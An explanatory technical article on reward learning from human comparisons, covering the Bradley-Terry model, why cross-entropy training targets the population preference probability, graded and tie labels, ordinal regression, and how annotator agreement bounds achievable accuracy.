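# The population preference probability as the target of reward learning, and how closely human annotators can approximate it

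## How reward models learn from human comparisons

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better, so that the responses people prefer get higher scores. They then use its scores in place of human judgements to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In early 2023, RLHF drew much of the attention in its field. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now treats it as one component of "post-training", alongside training models to imitate example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

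People disagree about which response is better, and a reward model has to turn that disagreement into scores. In theory, it should learn, for each pair of responses, the fraction of some population that would prefer the first to the second. No annotator can see that fraction, and each gives only one answer about a given pair. Whether a reward model can recover the fraction from such answers depends partly on mathematics and partly on how people behave when they annotate.

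### The data and what the scores are for

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a binary label for one annotator's choice between them. The label is 1 if the annotator chose response 1 and 0 if the annotator chose response 2.

Later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and gathered comparisons on some 33,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. To save time, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. Because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, shuffling them all into a single pool made the reward model overfit (fit the quirks of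 its training data) after one pass, so the team trained on all the pairs from a prompt together.

The reward model was a language model whose last layer had been replaced with one that produced a score instead of words. In the final stage, the main language model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the scores only approximate what people want and a language model can learn to exploit their flaws. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

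### From two scores to a probability

A score means nothing alone. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which others have used since to rank sports teams from match results. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two responses. The model then gives

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose response 1 scores 2 and response 2 scores 1. The difference is 1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5 and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, since only the difference counts. That difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a lead of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

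Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions that lead to the sigmoid curve. Every response has a fixed value, and each annotator sees that value with a personal bias added and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, then the share of annotators who pick response 1 is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in value. A normal distribution would give a different curve, known from the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to better empirical fit and convenience. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the act of comparison is random instead, so a good fit to Bradley-Terry does not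 show where the disagreement comes from.

### Why training recovers a share and not a verdict

The oracle preference probability, p, is the share of a stated population that would prefer response 1 to response 2 for a given prompt. For example, a user might ask for help declining a wedding invitation. Response 1 is a short, warm note, ready to send, and response 2 is a page on the etiquette of refusals. If 80 people in a population of 100 would choose the note, p is 0.8.

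An annotator must label this pair 1 or 0, rather than 0.8, even if the choice seems close. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats the annotator as a random draw from the population, so the label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss on these ones and zeros. Let q be the reward model's predicted probability that response 1 wins. The loss on one label is −log q if the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) if it is 0. The loss is small when the model gives the actual label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Averaged over the 100 people, the loss is 0.50 for q = 0.8, 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 0.93 for q = 0.99. Although the majority does prefer response 1, q = 0.99 gives a higher average loss than q = 0.5 because the loss on each of the 20 dissenting labels is so large.

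The training updates give the same result. Each label of 1 pushes the score difference up in proportion to 1 − q, and each label of 0 pushes it down in proportion to q. At q = 0.8, the 80 ones push up by 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the 20 zeros push down by 20 × 0.8 = 16, so the difference doesn't change. In general, the pushes balance when p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which holds only at q = p. This is an instance of a standard result, stated for any classifier in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), that expected cross-entropy reaches its minimum only at the true conditional probabilities.

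In practice, nobody asks 100 people about the wedding note. Sun and colleagues point out that a response in a preference dataset is usually compared with only one other response, once. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the same formula and had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots. If a pair had one label and its scores could take any value, the loss would keep falling as the score difference grew, and q would approach 1 or 0. A reward model avoids this because it computes all scores from features of the text with one set of parameters. A change that suits one pair therefore alters the scores of thousands of others, and the balance of 80 to 20 forms across pairs that the network treats alike. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted probabilities then shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true preference function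 is smooth enough and training comes close to the best possible fit. The proof does not establish how many comparisons a real system needs. As a cruder precaution against overfitting, practitioners mostly make a single pass through the data, according to Lambert.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act as judges that state a probability. They used 50,000 labels in two ways, either ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts or one label on each of 50,000, and compared the stated probabilities with the shares among ten new votes on each of 1,000 other prompts. For one judge, training on single labels with a squared-error reward gave a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.097 for training on the ten-label shares. With a logarithmic reward, which is closer to cross-entropy, single labels did only slightly better than the ten-label shares for that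 judge (0.093) and slightly worse for a second judge. The training methods differed along with the labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

An error of 0.076 is also fairly large, equivalent to a typical miss of about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance variation in ten independent votes can account for at most 0.025 of it. The votes came from another language model playing assorted personas. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn something about vote shares from binary labels, but it leaves open whether human labels would work as well.

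Some developers don't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model itself on the same labels with a cross-entropy loss. DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training.

### Accuracy and calibration

A reward model is usually measured by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs held out of training on which it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the annotators whose labels were used in training and 69.6% on the others. Some of the shortfall from 100% comes from disagreement among annotators. On the wedding pair, even a model that predicted p exactly would disagree with 20 of every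 100 annotators.

Accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher, so a model that gives a response a probability of 0.8 is as accurate on that pair as one that gives it 0.99. Calibration distinguishes them. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among all the pairs where it gives the favoured response a probability of 0.8, annotators choose that response 80% of the time. Expected calibration error, the common summary measure, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies.

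A model's accuracy and the quality of its probabilities can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues tracked an image classifier during training and found a period when its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the test images got worse. Reward models don't necessarily have this problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports calibration errors below 0.1 for several kinds of reward model on RewardBench, a popular test set, though these results exclude settings that had calibrated badly on validation data.

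A well-calibrated model can still estimate p incorrectly for individual pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a test set have p = 1 and half have p = 0.6. A model that predicts 0.8 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because p averages 0.8 across the set, but each prediction is off by 0.2.

How much the size of a reward model's score differences matters depends on how the model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which is correct for picking the best of several candidates. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, the size of the differences matters too. In the solution that Rafailov and colleagues give, the ideal language model multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a score difference that matches p = 0.8 multiplies the ratio of the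 wedding note's probability to its rival's by 4, and a difference that matches p = 0.99 multiplies it by 99. An overconfident reward model therefore pushes the language model much more strongly towards the majority's choice than the size of the majority justifies.

### Why annotators' labels differ

The annotators who gave the wedding pair its 20 zeros may simply have wanted something else, such as to understand the etiquette before writing. Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on expert judgement, note that even qualified annotators differ systematically in how they define a problem, interpret evidence and apply values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such differences are not annotation errors, but notes that telling them from errors remains hard in practice.

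A single person's judgement also varies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a numerical scale, and lists 44 cases in which one annotator gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. The paper selected these cases for their large gaps, so they don't show how often such gaps occur. It classifies 14 of them as preferences the annotator constructed on the spot, and only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

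Annotators also make mistakes. In one of the 44 cases, the chatbot had repeated the prompt word for word, and the same annotator scored the response both 47 and 1. The 1 fits such an obvious failure, and the 47 suggests careless reading. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a broader test, in which people annotated pairs that already had human-verified labels. On pairs with an uncontroversial answer, people working without AI tools matched the verified label 81% of the time, and help from a language model raised this to 87%. On pairs that were open to dispute, the same help raised agreement only from 76% to 77%. We would expect this difference if checking facts corrects mistakes but doesn't change tastes, although the verified labels may also contain mistakes.

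The training data doesn't record why an annotator gave a zero, so a zero from someone who cares about etiquette looks the same as one from a tired annotator who clicked the wrong button. Suppose that all 100 people prefer the note, but 40 of them answer at random. The 60 careful annotators give 60 ones, and the other 40 give about 20 ones and 20 zeros, so the labels again come to about 80 ones and 20 zeros. Cross-entropy training would then settle on about 0.8, even though everyone prefers the note.

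## The population preference probability and the labels that estimate it

A reward model learns the average of the labels for a pair, as the random answers on the wedding pair show, so it learns the population's preference only if the labels have the right average. Liu and colleagues build their theory of graded labels on this condition. They released the work as a preprint in November 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. In both versions, their central contributions are to state the condition, give a probability model for graded labels that meets it, and prove that finer grades leave a reward model less noise to fit.

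### The oracle and the annotator

The oracle preference probability, p, is also the chance that one person drawn at random from the population would prefer response 1. In statistics, an oracle is an imagined source of information that no real observer has, and here a label equal to p would require polling everyone in the population. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, p equals σ(r₁ − r₂), but the definition doesn't depend on that model. The value of p can change with the population, so among teachers of etiquette, p for the wedding note might be 0.3.

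Let Z be the label that a randomly drawn annotator gives to the pair. Z varies because annotators differ and because the same annotator may answer differently on another day. Marginal unbiasedness is the assumption that

E[Z | prompt, response 1, response 2] = p,

where E is the average over all of that variation. The assumption doesn't require any single label to be close to p. A binary label never equals p unless the population is unanimous. "Marginal" refers to the averaging over annotators, some of whom may lean consistently one way as long as others lean the other way.

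For binary labels, the assumption is true by definition if the annotators are a random sample of the population and each reports the response they prefer. The average of the ones and zeros is then the share of ones, which is the share of people who prefer response 1, regardless of how they form their preferences.

Both conditions can fail in practice. InstructGPT's contractors were not a random sample of its users, so their labels estimate p for people like the contractors. The 40 people who answered at random about the wedding pair broke the sincerity condition, which is why the labels averaged 0.8 when p was 1. A smaller problem is that a forced choice makes people with no preference guess, and p then includes their guesses.

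### Why graded labels need a stronger assumption

Many datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another, as well as which one they choose. Developers convert these ordinal labels into numbers, for instance 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for "tied", 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0 for "worse". The average of these numbers may not equal the population preference probability, even if the annotators are randomly sampled and answer sincerely.

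Suppose all 100 people find the wedding pair close. The 80 who prefer the note call it slightly better, and the 20 who prefer the page call the note slightly worse. Although everyone answers honestly, the labels average 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the 20 instead feel strongly and answer "worse", the average falls to 0.60, which is also the average for a pair on which 60 people strongly prefer one response and 40 strongly prefer the other. A pair with p = 0.8 and a pair with p = 0.6 can therefore have the same average label.

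"Slightly better" naturally describes how strongly one person prefers a response, whereas p is the share of people who prefer it. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference, and that strength matters for decisions under uncertainty but is hard to measure reliably.

For graded labels to average out to p, annotators would have to treat the grades as estimates of what other people would choose. An annotator who personally wants the page on etiquette would have to recognise that most people would take the note, and mark it as better. Individual estimates could be well off as long as the errors cancelled. Liu and colleagues support this with the "wisdom of the crowd", the finding that an average of many guesses can be very accurate, and cite *Vox Populi*, Francis Galton's account of a contest to guess the weight of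 an ox. Galton's result doesn't show whether annotators' guesses about one another err evenly in both directions, which would have to be tested.

### Splitting p between two grades

If p is 0.8 and the scale has no grade at 0.8, unbiased labels must mix at least two grades. Theorem 3.2 in the preprint by Liu and colleagues gives a simple way to do it. Find the neighbouring grades a and b on either side of p, and assign the upper one with probability

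P(Z = b) = (p − a) / (b − a),

and the lower one otherwise. The average is then exactly p. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the grades around 0.8 are 0.5 and 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

The amount of noise in such a label is its variance, the average squared distance from p, which works out at (p − a)(b − p). It falls quickly as the grades get closer together:

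| Grades available | Labels when p = 0.8 | Variance | Binary labels whose average is equally noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 (20%), 1 (80%) | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 (40%), 1 (60%) | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.01 | 16 |
| p itself | 0.8 (100%) | 0 | no finite number |

The last column shows that if annotators gave labels like those in the third row, one graded judgement would be worth 16 binary ones on this pair. A developer could then cut the annotation budget drastically.

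The middle rows also show how unusual the behaviour would be. With three grades, 60 people in 100 say the note is better, 40 say "tied", and nobody says the page is better, although 20 prefer it. People who reported their own preferences would not produce that pattern.

Other constructions are also unbiased. On the three-grade scale, let t be the share of annotators who answer "tied". For any t from 0 to 0.4, the remaining labels can be split between ones and zeros so that the average stays at 0.8, and the variance is then 0.16 − t/4. At t = 0.4 this is the two-grade rule, whose variance of 0.06 is the lowest the scale allows for that average. At t = 0 the labels are binary and the variance is 0.16.

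More grades don't always mean less noise. When the population is evenly split (p = 0.5), a scale with a "tied" option can record the probability exactly. A scale of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 has more grades but no midpoint, so its best unbiased label for the same population has variance 0.028. A finer scale is guaranteed not to increase noise only if it keeps all the grades of the coarser one and adds to them.

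### The same target for every unbiased label

Graded labels fit into ordinary reward-model training without a new loss function. The cross-entropy loss for a prediction q extends from ones and zeros to any label Z between them:

ℓ(q, Z) = −Z log q − (1 − Z) log(1 − q).

A label of 0.75 counts as three quarters of a vote for response 1 and a quarter of a vote for response 2. For a fixed q, the loss is a straight-line function of the label Z, a property Liu and colleagues call affinity. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average of Z, which is p, so it is the same as if the label had been p.

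We can check this with the wedding pair. If the model predicts q = 0.9, its loss is 0.105 on a label of 1 and 2.303 on a label of 0. With binary labels, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303, or about 0.545. With three grades, 60% of labels have a loss of 0.105 and the 40% that are ties have a loss of 1.204, halfway between the two, so the average is again about 0.545. Since the two loss curves are the same at every q, both are lowest at q = p. With unlimited data, then, unbiased binary and graded labels would train the same reward model, and the two kinds of label can go into one dataset. The argument applies to any loss that weights the two possible outcomes by Z and 1 − Z, including DPO's.

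Some uses of grades change this target. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular methods that alter the binary loss. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, required the preferred response's score to exceed the other's by a margin that grew with the grade, such as 3 points for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2, a project that collected graded human comparisons, multiplied the loss on each pair by 3, 2 or 1. If p is 0.8 and every label carries a margin of 1, the loss is lowest when the score difference implies a probability of about 0.90. If the 80 people who prefer the note feel strongly and have weight 3, while the 20 others have weight 1, the multiplied loss is lowest at a probability of 240/260, or 0.92. The margin exaggerates the majority and the multiplier weights votes by strength, so neither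 method estimates p, though a developer may want either effect.

### What less noise buys

Graded labels can have an advantage only when the data are finite. Liu and colleagues compare kinds of label through a relation they call hierarchical expectation, in which one label equals the average of a noisier label, given the first label's value.

A biased coin can turn a graded label into a binary one. A grade of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75, and a tie becomes 1 or 0 with equal chance. On the three-grade scale, the 60 ones stay ones and about half of the 40 ties become ones, giving about 80 ones and 20 zeros, the same as sincere binary labelling. Mathematically, then, a binary label is a graded label with a coin flip added. The flip adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the variance, which raises it from 0.06 to 0.16. In a summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues explain that someone who sees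 a tie but may answer only "better" or "worse" adds unnecessary noise with either answer. Likewise, any unbiased graded label is p with some rounding noise added.

Label noise matters because training selects the model with the lowest loss on the available labels. Suppose that p = 0.5 for a pair, and that one candidate model predicts 0.9 and another predicts 0.1. On the label 0.5, both have a loss of 1.20. If a coin flip sets the label to 0 or 1 instead, the model whose prediction is closer to that label has a loss of only 0.11. Training would select that model, although both predictions are equally far from p.

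Rademacher complexity measures how far a whole class of models can exploit chance in this way. Take n training pairs and attach to each a random sign, εᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then look for the model q in the class whose losses line up best with the signs, and average over signs and datasets:

R = E[ max over q of (1/n) Σ εᵢ ℓ(qᵢ, Zᵢ) ].

The signs carry no information, so a class that can match them closely can also match chance patterns in the labels. Under a standard bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a true loss of at most its training loss plus 2R plus a term that shrinks as n grows.

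The proof that grades help takes two steps. Because the loss is a straight line in the label, swapping binary labels for graded ones replaces each loss with its average over the coin flips. And the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima, since a single model has to serve all the flips at once instead of a different model being free to suit each one. Liu and colleagues conclude that

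R(p itself) ≤ R(graded labels) ≤ R(binary labels)

for any unbiased graded labels.

The argument applies to any soft label with the right average, including the share of people who choose response 1 when several randomly chosen people each give a sincere binary label. This share is unbiased by construction and requires no guesswork from annotators. With two people and p = 0.8, the share is 1 with probability 0.64, 0.5 with probability 0.32 and 0 with probability 0.04, and its variance is 0.08. With ten people, the variance is 0.016. However, these labels need two and ten judgements per pair, while a graded scale is meant to achieve a similar reduction with one. For a fixed budget, collecting more votes per pair also means labelling fewer pairs, a trade-off that Li and colleagues tested with their simulated personas.

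Liu and colleagues point to another application in knowledge distillation, where developers train a small "student" model on the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". A teacher's probability of 0.8 for a pair is a less noisy label than a single vote. If the teacher's probabilities are correct on average, the ordering implies that the student has less noise to fit. If they are not, the student learns the teacher's errors, and more data does not correct them. A developer who trains a reward model on another language model's probabilities makes the same tradeoff, accepting possible bias in return for lower variance.

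### How far the ordering reaches

The inequalities can hold with equality. If an annotator uses only the ends of a five-point scale, the labels are binary and the complexity is the same as with a binary scale. Adding a "slightly better" button therefore helps only if annotators use the middle grades, and use them so that the average stays at p.

The inequalities also concern one term of an upper bound on the error, and a smaller bound does not imply a smaller error. For networks with billions of parameters, such bounds are usually too loose to predict how a trained model will perform, so the size of any improvement has to be measured in experiments. Liu and colleagues ran such experiments and found favourable results for graded labels and for including a share of ties.

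The comparison also assumes that the labels are unbiased, and bias is a more serious risk than variance because more data doesn't reduce it. The 100 honest people who all found the wedding pair close gave graded labels that averaged 0.65 instead of 0.8, with a variance of 0.04. Averaging n such labels gives an expected squared error of 0.15² + 0.04/n, or 0.0225 + 0.04/n, while averaging n binary labels from the same people gives 0.16/n. With one label, the graded version is much better, at 0.0625 against 0.16. The two are about equal at five labels, and at 20 labels the binary average has an error of 0.008 and the graded average about 0.025. A reward model pools information across thousands of similar pairs, so its situation is probably closer to the large-n case, where a noisy label with the right average is safer.

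### Which number "slightly better" should stand for

One way to reduce the bias is to tell annotators what the grades mean. Liu and colleagues propose guidelines that define the grades by the population, so that "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators would then answer a question that has a correct answer instead of interpreting a vague phrase about strength. They would also have to estimate other people's preferences rather than report their own, and experiments on annotators provide evidence on whether they can.

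The probability for "slightly better" isn't fixed. The preprint's guideline uses 75%, its conclusion mentions 70%, and its experiments code the grade as 0.8. In the summary that accompanies the ICML version, Liu and colleagues translate "slightly better" as 60%. These numbers look more like illustrations than estimates, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one, but the choice affects training. If every annotator marks a pair "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.41 for a label of 0.6, 1.10 for 0.75 and 1.39 for 0.8. A language model trained on those scores, with a penalty strength of 1, would multiply the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 1.5, 3 or 4, respectively.

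Afsharrad and colleagues object to fixed numbers in general. They cite a soft-label scheme that assigns 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four levels of preference, and call the assignment arbitrary because it is not based on an account of how people choose grades. Fixed numbers need not be entirely arbitrary, since they should satisfy marginal unbiasedness, but finding numbers that do requires knowing p for some pairs. The alternative is to model how annotators choose grades and estimate the meaning of each grade from the data.

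### Models with a separate outcome for ties

Statisticians faced this problem with ties long before reward models existed. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the classical answers to Glenn and David (1960), Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). All three treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability instead of as half a vote for each side.

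In the Rao-Kupper model, an annotator declares a winner only if the perceived difference passes a threshold. With Δ = r₁ − r₂ and a parameter θ of at least 1,

P(response 1 wins) = σ(Δ − log θ) and P(response 1 wins or ties) = σ(Δ + log θ).

At θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula is Bradley-Terry. Davidson instead started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the strengths of the two responses. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, he made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, and his model satisfies the axiom while Rao and Kupper's does not. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that Davidson's model needs one extra parameter for how common ties are, and that the right value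 varies by setting.

The wedding pair illustrates the difference. If the scores imply odds of 4 to 1 for the note, p would be 0.8 in a forced choice. Under Rao-Kupper with θ = 2, annotators choose the note 66.7% of the time, tie 22.2% and choose the page 11.1%. Under Davidson's model with its tie parameter set to 1, the figures are 57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3%. Many developers discard ties and train on the remaining votes. This doesn't distort the estimate under Davidson's model, because those votes still split 4 to 1. Under Rao-Kupper they split 6 to 1, so a reward model trained on them would estimate p at 0.86.

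Coding ties as 0.5 gives the wrong average in both models, 0.78 for Rao-Kupper and 0.71 for Davidson. Both models are therefore incompatible with marginal unbiasedness whenever some annotators choose "tied" and the population isn't evenly split. Liu and colleagues reject tie models for reward learning, and the disagreement is about why annotators choose "tied." In a tie model, the label means that an annotator sees little difference between the responses. For Liu and colleagues, it has to mean, on average, that the annotator expects the population to divide evenly. An annotator who finds the responses equally good and one who expects the population to be strongly but evenly divided would both choose "tied," so the label alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

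Others have used the tie models in language-model training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* builds both versions into DPO, so that training on pairs labelled as ties brings their two scores closer. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to reward learning and reports benefits, but leaves datasets with human-labelled ties to future work.

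### Learning the thresholds from the data

Ordinal regression extends the threshold idea to any number of grades. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* identifies the Rao-Kupper model as its simplest case, an "ordered logit" with one threshold on each side of zero. Afsharrad and colleagues apply the general version to reward models. An annotator forms an impression of the difference between two responses, equal to Δ plus logistic noise. Thresholds divide the possible impressions into segments, one for each grade, and the annotator reports the grade whose segment contains the impression. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the observed grades as likely as possible, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a score difference "slightly better" represents.

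With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and Δ = 1.39 for the wedding pair, the model predicts that 35% of annotators will answer "better", 36% "slightly better", 16% "tied", 10% "slightly worse" and 3% "worse". If the same annotators had to make a binary choice, they would choose the note whenever their impression was above zero, which has probability σ(1.39) = 0.8. So p can be recovered from the scores if the noise is logistic and annotators rely on the same impression when forced to choose.

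Coding those five grades in quarter steps would give an average label of 0.72, which is below p. If annotators follow an ordered logit with a "tied" grade and thresholds symmetric about zero, any symmetric coding between 0 and 1 gives an average closer to 0.5 than p is, so fixed soft labels understate every majority. No fixed coding can correct this for all pairs, so the ordered logit and marginal unbiasedness for graded labels cannot both hold.

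Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when thresholds are learned and a model sorts every training pair into the correct segment, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. They prevent this growth by penalizing large thresholds. The size of the score differences then depends partly on the strength of that penalty, which weakens the case for reading σ(Δ) as p.

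Their experiments covered 12 combinations of two human-labelled datasets with seven grades (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), three language models and two test sets. The version with symmetric thresholds had a higher overall score than soft labels in 11 of the 12. It scored higher than all five other methods, two of which were their own variants, in 7 of the 12. These scores measure how often a model ranks the better response first, which a model can do well even when its estimates of p are poor.

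Two other results bear more directly on estimation. On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time, below the roughly 85% within one grade reported in the paper's introduction. On RewardBench, the mean score gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 0.50, against 3.83 for a model trained with the binary loss. Read as log-odds, these gaps correspond to 62% and 98% confidence in the wrong response. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the thresholds, because the penalty restrains the scale of the scores and all the models made eight passes through the data, whereas training is usually limited to a single pass to prevent overconfidence.

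Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels by one grade to imitate annotators who misuse the scale. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Thresholds can shift to compensate for this kind of error, which is not possible in a scheme where "slightly better" always means 0.75.

### Learning a distribution of scores

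*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the grades in the reward model's output and needs only binary labels for training. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model gives each response a probability for every whole-number rating from 1 to 9, using a language model's next-word probabilities for those digits. The predicted probability that response 1 wins is the probability that a rating drawn from response 1's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from response 2's. When the model is later used to provide rewards, each response's reward is its average rating under that distribution, so differences between rewards are no longer log-odds of p.

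The paper presents the ability to represent disagreement as an advantage. A response that some people love and others hate can have a score distribution with peaks at 9 and 1, whereas Bradley-Terry gives it a single score. Suppose the wedding note gets 9 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, while the page on etiquette always gets 5. The note then wins with probability 0.8. The same is true if the note always gets 5 and the page gets 1 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2, so the binary labels for this pair fit a divisive note and a divisive page equally well. Comparisons with other responses, or information about the quality of each response on its own, could help separate the two cases.

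An additional training stage supplies the second kind of information by using labels that rate individual responses as "good", "normal" or "bad". On RewardBench, this stage lowered the expected calibration error of a 32-billion-parameter model from 10.6% to 5.2%. The test grouped the model's ratings into these three levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The improvement therefore applies to ratings of single responses. The test did not measure how closely the predicted winning probabilities match the shares of a population that prefer each response.

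## How accurate a reward model can be when people disagree

Because people disagree, even a reward model that predicted p exactly would get some test labels wrong. Its accuracy has a limit below 100%, which depends on how divided people are over the pairs in the test set. This limit is one minus the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach with the information it has.

### The ceiling and the agreement rate

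Suppose that one annotator, drawn at random from the population, labels each test pair. A predictor that picks response 1 is right with probability p, and one that picks response 2 is right with probability 1 − p. The best available strategy is to pick whichever response most people prefer, so the ceiling over a whole test set is

C = E[max(p, 1 − p)] = (1 + E[m]) / 2,

where E is the average over pairs and m = |2p − 1| is the preference margin, which is 0 when the population is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, state the same fact as an error rate, the average of min(p, 1 − p).

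Now put a second random annotator in the predictor's place. Both annotators choose response 1 with probability p² and both choose response 2 with probability (1 − p)², so their agreement rate is

A = E[p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 + E[m²]) / 2.

Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is at most m, so A is at most C. On the wedding pair, the best predictor matches an annotator 80% of the time, while a second annotator does so only 68% of the time. This is because the second annotator sometimes sides with the minority, which the best predictor never does.

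The agreement rate also limits C from above. The average of m can't exceed the square root of the average of m², which equals 2A − 1, so

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Three pairs show how the quantities relate:

| p | Margin m | Ceiling | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

If A alone is known and equals 0.66, C must lie between 0.66 and 0.78. An agreement rate of 0.63 gives a range of 0.63 to 0.755, and one of 0.73 gives 0.73 to 0.84. Developers have reported figures close to 0.63 and 0.73 for preference data.

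Where C falls within its range depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. With A = 0.63, C is 0.63 if people are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 0.755 if they split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair. Real test sets presumably fall between these extremes. If a reward model scores 0.70 on a large test set with A = 0.63, C must be at least about 0.70, and the model can gain at most 5.5 more points. If A is 0.73, the same score leaves between 3 and 14 points to gain.

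### Why agreement is not the ceiling

Researchers have often treated the agreement rate as the highest score a model could reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui found this claim in journal articles, university lectures and textbook slides, and tested it with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022). They gave each item a random number x from a normal distribution, and two simulated annotators independently assigned the item to class 1 with probability σ(x). Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple model on the pooled training labels.

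Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. (F1 is close to accuracy when the two classes are equally common.) Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between annotators. The formulas above predict these results well. For p = σ(x), they give a C of about 0.675 and an A of about 0.587. With balanced classes, kappa is E[m] for the best model and E[m²] for a second annotator, which come to 0.35 and 0.17.

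The model's advantage comes entirely from always choosing the more likely label. If it estimated p exactly but sampled its labels according to p, it would match an annotator at rate A, as a randomly chosen person would.

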